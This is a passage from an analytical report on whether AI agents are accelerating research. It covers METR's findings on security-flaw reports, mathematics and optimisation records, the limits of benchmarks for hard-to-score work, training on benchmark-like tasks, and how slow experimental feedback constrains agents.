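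Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may choose harder or vaguer ones as agents improve. That would hold down the success rate and hide some of the progress. The low figures still matter under either explanation, because an agent that can't be relied on for a 15-minute job needs supervision, which reduces its value to the firm.

### Whether discoveries have sped up

If agents were already speeding up research in general, the rate of discoveries should have increased. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for such an increase in public records and got three different answers.

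Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. The data-transfer program cURL had 36 disclosed vulnerabilities by late June 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025, or about eight times the 2025 rate. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, had 39 by early August, compared with six in 2025. Most of the additional reports for the two programs credited AI.

Progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but METR found this difficult to measure. The number of combinatorics papers per month rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor guide to their value. In 2026, AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists by August, which METR called weak evidence of acceleration. That count predates the Navier–Stokes result, which OpenAI announced in September. Solutions to Paul Erdős's problems also appeared to be coming faster, but METR found it hard to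 construct a reliable historical baseline.

METR found no clear acceleration across seven long-running optimisation efforts, including the NanoGPT and CIFAR speedruns, file compression and the chess program Stockfish. Optimisation is the kind of work that most resembles the tasks in this report's reward curves. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in that rate. Only one accepted change to Stockfish credits a language model, and it made the program 0.6 per cent faster.

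METR finds this somewhat puzzling, because optimisation problems offer quick feedback and a clear score, and agents have set records on several of them. One explanation is that experts had already made most of the improvements within an agent's reach, which would support the expectation of jumps followed by stalls. But METR also suggests that companies may have spent much more on finding security flaws, or may be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret. We therefore can't tell from public records whether AI research itself is accelerating.

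The differences between fields are evidence against using a single forecast for all research. A forecast of discoveries based only on benchmark scores would have been roughly right about security flaws but wrong about Stockfish.

### Work that is hard to score

Most of the trends above come from tasks that software can grade. The largest risk in projecting them is assuming that agents will do equally well where success is a matter of judgment. METR's November update included two such tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

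The same problem affects ordinary programming. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. If a curve predicts that 90 per cent of changes will pass the tests, the share that is usable may therefore be lower.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that many people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving more slowly at it. Todd finds rapid progress on nearly every kind of task, including conceptual reasoning, and thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check.

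This disagreement depends on whether the horizons on benchmarks and in offices double at the same rate. A horizon 33 times shorter, as in Naam's comparison for OpenAI, is about five doublings behind. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the office horizon stays 18 months behind. If the office horizon doubles only every seven months, the ratio between them grows from 33 to about 180 in 18 months. Naam reports that the gap widened between June and October, which supports the slower rate, but four months of data from changing office work can't settle the question. Repeated measurements on a fixed set of judgment tasks would be more informative.

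### Practice on the test and slow experiments

A trend can also overstate general ability if developers train their models on tasks like those in the benchmark. Training by trial and error works best on tasks whose answers software can check, and those tasks are also the easiest to turn into tests. ByteDance has published 51 of the *EdgeBench* tasks, so later models could practise on them. Choosing tasks on which models' first attempts are similar protects against models that already know the answers, but not against models that have practised submitting work, reading the score and revising it in the same kind of environment. Learning speed would then rise more on *EdgeBench* than on other tasks. The best check is to test old and new models on tasks written after both were trained.

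Projections are least reliable for work with slow or expensive feedback. GPT-5.5's 224 submissions in the gravitational-wave task took 12 hours. If each had required a week-long laboratory experiment, the same sequence would have taken more than four years. Running experiments in parallel saves time only when they don't depend on each other's results, and each one still costs money.

Faster agents can shorten only the part of a project that isn't spent waiting. Suppose a drug study takes 100 days, 50 of them waiting for cells to grow. An agent that does everything else ten times faster finishes in 55 days, and an agent that works instantly still needs 50. To finish sooner, it would have to choose better experiments and run fewer of them. How fast an agent learns during two hours of quick feedback is poor evidence that it can do this.
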